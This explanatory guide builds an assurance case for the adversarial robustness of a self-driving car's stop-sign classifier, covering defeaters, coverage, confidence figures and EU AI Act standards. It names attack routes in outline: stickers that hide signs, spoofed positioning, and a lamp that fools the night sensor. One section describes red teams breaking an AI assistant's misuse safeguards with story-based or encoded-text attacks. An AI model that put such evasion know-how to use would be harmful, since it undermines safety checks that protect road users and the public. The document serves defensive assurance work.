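After a repair and a retest, somebody still has to decide whether the system may go back into use. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision. A coverage percentage is not a sufficient reason by itself, because it means little if the list of attacks was poor or the searches were weak.

### Five claims and their defeaters

The argument for the traffic-sign classifier needs five claims. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient, and the table gives the most serious one for each claim.

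| Claim | Main evidence | Most serious defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The threat analysis is adequate | The system diagram, a dated list of attacks, a reason for every omission, and a review by outsiders | Attackers can use a class of attack that nobody listed |
| The coverage model represents the analysis | A link from every row of the threat table to the coverage items, and a reason for every excluded combination | One level combines attacks that the classifier resists to different degrees |
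| Testers searched each item hard enough | Logs of each search, the checks on it, and at least one adaptive attack | A fault in the search made the classifier look robust |
| The remaining failures are tolerable | Success rates for each item, tests of the whole car, and harm ratings from the safety analysis | The attacker can choose a place where the car's other safeguards fail |
| The tested system is the deployed one | Fingerprints of the weights, the image-processing software and the settings | The car prepares its images differently from the test equipment |

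The conclusion needs all five. A weak search, for example, produces low success rates, which then make the remaining failures look tolerable.

The wording of the conclusion affects how hard it is to defend. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a strong claim that deserves little confidence and a weaker one that deserves more. One successful sticker attack would disprove the claim that no attack can make the car drive through a stop sign. The team could claim instead that, in daylight and on surveyed roads, an attacker within the threat model cannot make the car drive through a mapped stop sign by changing what the camera records. The team then needs separate evidence for each condition.

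### The argument for the traffic-sign classifier

For the threat analysis, the team compares its list with the NIST taxonomy and a dated release of ATLAS, then asks outsiders to look for gaps. The SCSC suggests a series of red-team sessions. Participants propose hostile actions, engineers use tests or simulations to work out the consequences, and the next session starts from those results. The guidance also covers actions other than hacking, such as pedestrians and cyclists positioning themselves to influence a car's path, which no test of the sign classifier would include.

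The team cannot claim that its list of attacks is complete. If comparing two teams' findings suggests that both missed about four kinds of attack, the assurance case should report that estimate. The claim that the analysis is adequate then depends partly on whether the rest of the car limits the harm from an unlisted attack.

To show that the coverage model represents the analysis, the team links each row of the threat table to the items that test it. The team also has to defend its exclusions. If it excludes projected light in bright sun, for example, it should cite light measurements and state the minimum projector brightness that would invalidate the exclusion.

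The evidence should include the searches that went wrong. In the earlier example, PGD hid the stop sign in 12% of photographs before the testers dealt with the rounded pixel values, and in 59% afterwards. An assessor who sees both figures, and how the testers found the fault, can judge whether the testers would notice another one.

### An untested condition

Suppose the test track closes at sunset. The team runs its four night tests at dusk instead, so it still covers every pair that doesn't involve night. That is 76 of the 88 pairs in the coverage model, or 86%. The other 12 combine night with a manipulation, a knowledge level, a goal or a distance.

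The team decides that automated driving will not be available at night. The 12 pairs should stay in the model, because these attacks are still possible and only the limit on use keeps the car from encountering them. The team should report 76 pairs tested and 12 handled by a limit on use, rather than 100% coverage, and then give evidence that the limit works.

That evidence has its own defeaters. If the car uses a light sensor to recognise night, an attacker could shine a lamp at the sensor and keep automated driving switched on. The team can guard against this by also calculating sunset from the clock and the car's position, and switching automated driving off if either method indicates darkness. Tunnels need a separate rule because they are dark during the day.

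The car also needs something safe to do when the limit takes effect. The SCSC points out that stopping is not always safe, such as in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. The car must therefore warn the driver well before sunset and find somewhere to park if the driver does not take over.

### A second source of information

The classifier has a serious weakness if a sticker can hide a stop sign from it in 59% of photographs, even though hiding the sign throughout a car's approach is harder. The team therefore makes the car stop at every stop sign on its map, whatever the classifier reports. Ordinary software can apply this rule, so engineers can check it with requirements-based tests and MC/DC coverage. The rule also protects against unforeseen attacks on the camera, which partly makes up for gaps in the threat analysis.

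Suppose the map is missing 2% of stop signs. At a junction chosen at random, the sticker hides the sign and the map lacks it in 59% × 2%, or about 1.2%, of cases. An attacker who has the same map can pick a junction where the sign is missing, which raises the figure to 59%. Restricting operation to surveyed roads reduces this risk, but signs put up after the last survey are still vulnerable.

Even a 1.2% failure rate might be too high, because a sticker stays on the sign and affects every car that passes. If 500 of these cars pass in a day, about six will miss the sign. The safety analysis should therefore consider the harm from one sticker over the time it is likely to stay up, as well as the harm from one car's approach.

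Using the map makes new attacks possible. The car has to know where it is, so someone who fakes its satellite positioning signal may make it look up the wrong junction. The team should add this to the list of attacks on the whole car. If the car always follows the more cautious source, a false stop sign could make it brake on a fast road.

Several sensors can fail at the same time. The SCSC gives the example of a vehicle with several sensors, some of which work poorly in fog. Fog alone may not cause an accident, but it can leave the vehicle one failure away from danger. If the team added a laser scanner to recognise the octagonal outline of a stop sign, it would have to show what happens when fog keeps the scanner from detecting the outline and a sticker makes the camera misread the sign.

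*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in the assurance case for a small drone. The drone detected hazards by combining radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft. The argument assumed that several sensors were more reliable than one, but when individual sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions.

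### Evidence that the tested car is the deployed car

To show that the test results apply, the team needs matching records for the camera, the cropping software, the classifier and the rule that uses the map. A fingerprint of the weights is not enough, because the rounding that made the PGD results misleading was in the cropping software.

A manufacturer may also sell several versions. SCSC objective COM2-7 requires developers to test each variant of an algorithm appropriately, and the guidance suggests that an updated version can count as a variant of the previous one. If cars in two countries use differently trained classifiers, the manufacturer needs results for both. It can reuse one classifier's result for the other only if it can explain why the difference in training does not affect that item.

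### Finding and recording defeaters

People who built a system tend to overlook reasons it might fail. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outsiders explicitly to find flaws in the safety case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) offer a checklist for this work in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They examined six safety arguments from ten papers and sorted the defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, changes in context, invalid evidence, faulty requirements, structural weaknesses, adversarial actions and uncertainty.

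Arguing from ignorance is a logical fallacy that treats a claim as true because nobody has proved it false, as in "No attack succeeded, so the classifier is robust." Uncertainty includes unknown unknowns, such as a class of attack that the analysis doesn't list.

The checklist has only one subtype of adversarial defeater, malicious intent, and leaves the details to specialised taxonomies. It can remind a reviewer to ask about attackers, but it won't suggest specific attacks, such as those using a projector or a sticker. Its creators also warn that fixed categories may make reviewers less creative, which is a danger when the most serious defeater is new.

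Once someone finds a defeater, the team has to keep track of it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar et al.) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, organised under six questions. A card for the night restriction might read as follows.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The car may mistake night for day and continue automated driving in conditions that nobody tested |
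| Why does it matter? | Twelve of the 88 pairs involve night, and the argument assumes that the car can recognise it |
| Who found it? | An outside reviewer with experience of attacks on sensors |
| When does it apply? | After sunset and in tunnels; review after any change to the light sensor or its software |
| Where is it? | The light sensor and the software that switches off automated driving |
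| How does the team respond? | Check the clock and position as well as the sensor; the remaining risk is a lamp aimed at the sensor in a tunnel missing from the map |

The last entry is the most useful because it records the problems the solution leaves open. In the drone example, engineers restricted the camera's angle to keep it from pointing near the sun, but this was not possible on every model of drone, and several sensors could still degrade at once.

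Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters were too vague to use and amounted to "unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records and resolves many minor problems but leaves out the serious ones. Cards make this easier to detect but do not prevent it. So far the only evidence for the cards is worked examples by their inventors, who have not yet studied how other people use them and leave that to future work.

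### The case for a confidence figure

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking assurance cases. It involves checking whether the argument is logically sound and looking for defeaters, and it lets developers express their remaining confidence as a probability. Barrett and colleagues applied it to part of a safety case for an advanced AI model, where the claim was that the model lacked the ability to help with serious cyberattacks.

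A confidence figure differs from the probability of an accident. Barrett and colleagues compare it to confidence in a weather forecaster. A forecaster who says "It will be sunny tomorrow" may deserve 95% confidence because such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. An assurance case has no comparable record, so its figure usually comes from judgement.

They combined the confidence in individual parts of the argument in two ways. If *d*ᵢ is the doubt about claim *i*, meaning the probability that it is false, then adding the doubts gives

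probability that all the claims hold ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

This is true however the claims are related. If the claims are independent, the exact probability is the product

(1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₙ)

In Barrett and colleagues' seven-part fragment of a safety case, both methods required 99.3% confidence in each part to reach about 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can justify such high figures, particularly for judgements about the future. A full safety case also has many more parts.

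If we have 90% confidence in each of the five claims about the sign classifier, adding up the five 10% doubts gives an overall confidence of at least 50%. Multiplying the confidences gives 59%, but this assumes the claims are independent, and they are not, because a poor threat analysis also leads to a poor coverage model. In the extreme case, where a single mistake would make all five claims false together, the overall confidence is 90%. The same judgements can support any figure from 50% to 90%, depending on how the claims are related.

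Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that making them is useful even if the result is rough, because it shows which doubts matter most, lets a team compare two versions of an argument, and gives some indication of when further work would add little. Barrett and colleagues suggest choosing which defeater to tackle first by its effect on confidence and on the logic, the chance that it is real, and the effort needed to resolve it. For the car, checking that the test equipment uses the same cropping software as the car might take a day, and a mismatch could invalidate every result, so that check should come before a month-long search for a new kind of sticker.

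The numbers could also become more reproducible. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues tried a version that replaced the experts with language models so that others could repeat the process. But repeatable estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models share blind spots.

### The case against a confidence figure

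The main objection is that a precise figure can hide how little anyone knows. The 2025 taxonomy lists "pseudo-precision" as a fallacy, with the example of a drone operator who considers a flight safe because gusts are forecast at 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18. "We are 94% confident that the threat analysis is adequate" has the same fault, since nobody can count how often such analyses turn out to be adequate. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar et al.) adds that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour.

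The objection is much weaker for quantities that testers can measure. For example, other people can check an upper limit derived from the rule of three. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers who want to make a claim about probability state and justify the figure within the argument, rather than attach a general confidence score from outside.

A coverage argument is better when it gives numbers for attack success rates, judge errors and attempt coverage, and describes doubts about completeness in words. The team can still use rough probabilities to plan its work. It should not give a manager one overall percentage, such as 95%, as the reason to approve the system, because the manager could not tell whether the missing 5% was measurement error or an entire class of attack.

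### Linking red-team effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a numerical estimate of harm in its argument. Its example is an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause serious harm. The developer pays a red team to get past the assistant's safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. The developer then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how many people would make that effort and how much harm would follow.

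A much simplified calculation, with invented figures, shows why effort matters:

expected incidents per year = people who try × share who persist long enough × share of those who then cause harm

Suppose 200 people a year try to break the assistant's safeguards, which takes ten hours. If 5% of them would persist that long, and 1% of those who succeed go on to cause harm, the estimate is 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.1 incidents a year, or one every ten years. If somebody then finds a method that takes one hour, and 40% of people would persist that long, the estimate rises eightfold to 0.8 a year, even though the assistant has not changed.

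This approach improves on a bare attack success rate because it allows for safeguards that can be worth having even if experts can break them. The developer can also update the estimate during use as the red team finds quicker methods. The weak point is the model of attackers. A red team can measure how long it takes to break a safeguard, but not how many people want to cause harm or how long they would keep trying. Once somebody publishes a working attack, others can copy it in minutes, so the red team's figure of ten hours may no longer apply.

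The calculation also depends on the coverage model. If the red team spent all ten hours on fictional stories, it has not measured how long an attack with encoded text would take. The developer should therefore record the effort for each kind of attack and base the estimate on the kind that took the least.

### What published guidance leaves open

No published guidance settles all five claims, but each of the main documents helps with some of them.

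The SCSC objectives cover the widest range. COM2-5 concerns coverage, COM1-1 includes a warning about poisoned data from outside suppliers, and PLT3-4 requires appropriate protection from deliberate attempts to cause harm. The guidance also recommends considering a combined safety and security case. Developers are expected to provide evidence that they have met each objective, but they may argue that an objective needs only superficial treatment in their application, and the assessor has to decide whether they are right. In 2022, the SCSC did not regard the objectives as proven through use.

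AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is closer to a template for the argument. It guides a team through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a pattern for its part of the assurance case. The method fits the sign classifier well, but its verification stage tests whether the model meets the safety requirements the team has written. If those requirements don't mention attackers, a team could complete the stage without running an adversarial test. The assessor should therefore check that the threat table has led to specific requirements.

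ETSI's report on security testing is more technical and describes ways to generate attacks, judge the results and decide when to stop. However, all its coverage criteria, such as neuron coverage and surprise adequacy, measure activity inside the network, so meeting them does not show that a team searched hard enough for each attack. The report also covers only the testing of individual components, not of how they work together. For the car, that excludes the map, the driver and the response to a well-printed poster.

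### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, but it does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the Annex III uses.

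Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A developer who plans to retrain an older system should therefore find out whether retraining would bring it under the Act.

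The Act applies indirectly to some products. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that Articles 102 to 109 require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account. The amended aviation law, for example, requires this when the Commission makes rules on AI safety components. A car manufacturer should check how the requirements apply to its vehicles before it cites Article 15 in an assurance case.

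The technical details will come from standards, which are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

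The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the public enquiry in Germany ends on 15 July, according to DIN's German edition (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that standards of this kind can skip the formal vote if the enquiry has a positive result. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version, so the first published standard could contain problems that reviewers had already pointed out.

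The draft covers poisoned data and models, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Its section on testing has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, stating what the attacker knows, setting acceptance criteria, and deciding which events in a system's life require new tests. These clauses match much of the coverage argument. The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so the assurance case would again need to address the theft of an update server's password separately.

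Some of the wording leaves room for judgement. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which, like the NIST taxonomy's description of evasion, does not fit a poster well. Its definition of model evasion is broader and includes any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, so a team that tested only small changes could miss much of what it covers. Providers may also use alternative measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the choice in their documentation. CEN and CENELEC state that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, so a team that conformed to the standard would still need to examine the defeaters.

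### What should reopen the argument

An assurance case describes a particular system and what people knew about attacks as of a particular date. The team should decide before release which events will require a review, because afterwards there is pressure to treat every change as minor.

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone demonstrates a new attack class | The threat analysis, and everything that depends on it | Add the class to the coverage model, test it, and review similar omissions |
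| The developer retrains the classifier | All earlier search results | Repeat the searches, including those for old attack classes |
| The car gains a new input channel, such as sign data by radio | The system diagram and the list of entry points | Repeat the threat analysis for the channel and its effect on existing safeguards |
| An attack becomes cheaper | The budget, the feasibility ratings and the reasons for omitting attacks | Recalculate the risk and extend the search where the old budget is too small |

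If an attack later requires fewer resources, a team that plotted the success rate against the attacker's budget may only need to read a different point on the curve. A team that tested a single budget has to run the attack again.

An update to the cropping software should prompt new tests too, even if the classifier's weights stay the same. ETSI also warns that systems that keep learning during use can become less secure without any update. They need regularly scheduled tests as well as tests after particular events.

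The team must have a way to learn that an event has happened. SCSC objective PLT1-6 calls for monitoring that can identify new hazards, including emerging cyber threats, and the guidance suggests comparing vehicles across a fleet. If 40 cars report a stop sign at a junction on Monday and the next 40 report "speed limit 80" on Tuesday, somebody should inspect the sign. This monitoring can detect an attack before anyone understands how it works. It will miss an attack that affects only one car, so the team also needs to follow new research and each release of ATLAS.

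The cars will still be on the road during a review, which may take weeks, so the assurance case should name the person who can restrict the system and state which restriction applies to each kind of doubt. If a new attack using light works only at dusk, the manufacturer might end automated driving an hour before sunset each day until the tests are complete. If nobody knows when the attack works, the manufacturer may have to withdraw automated driving altogether.
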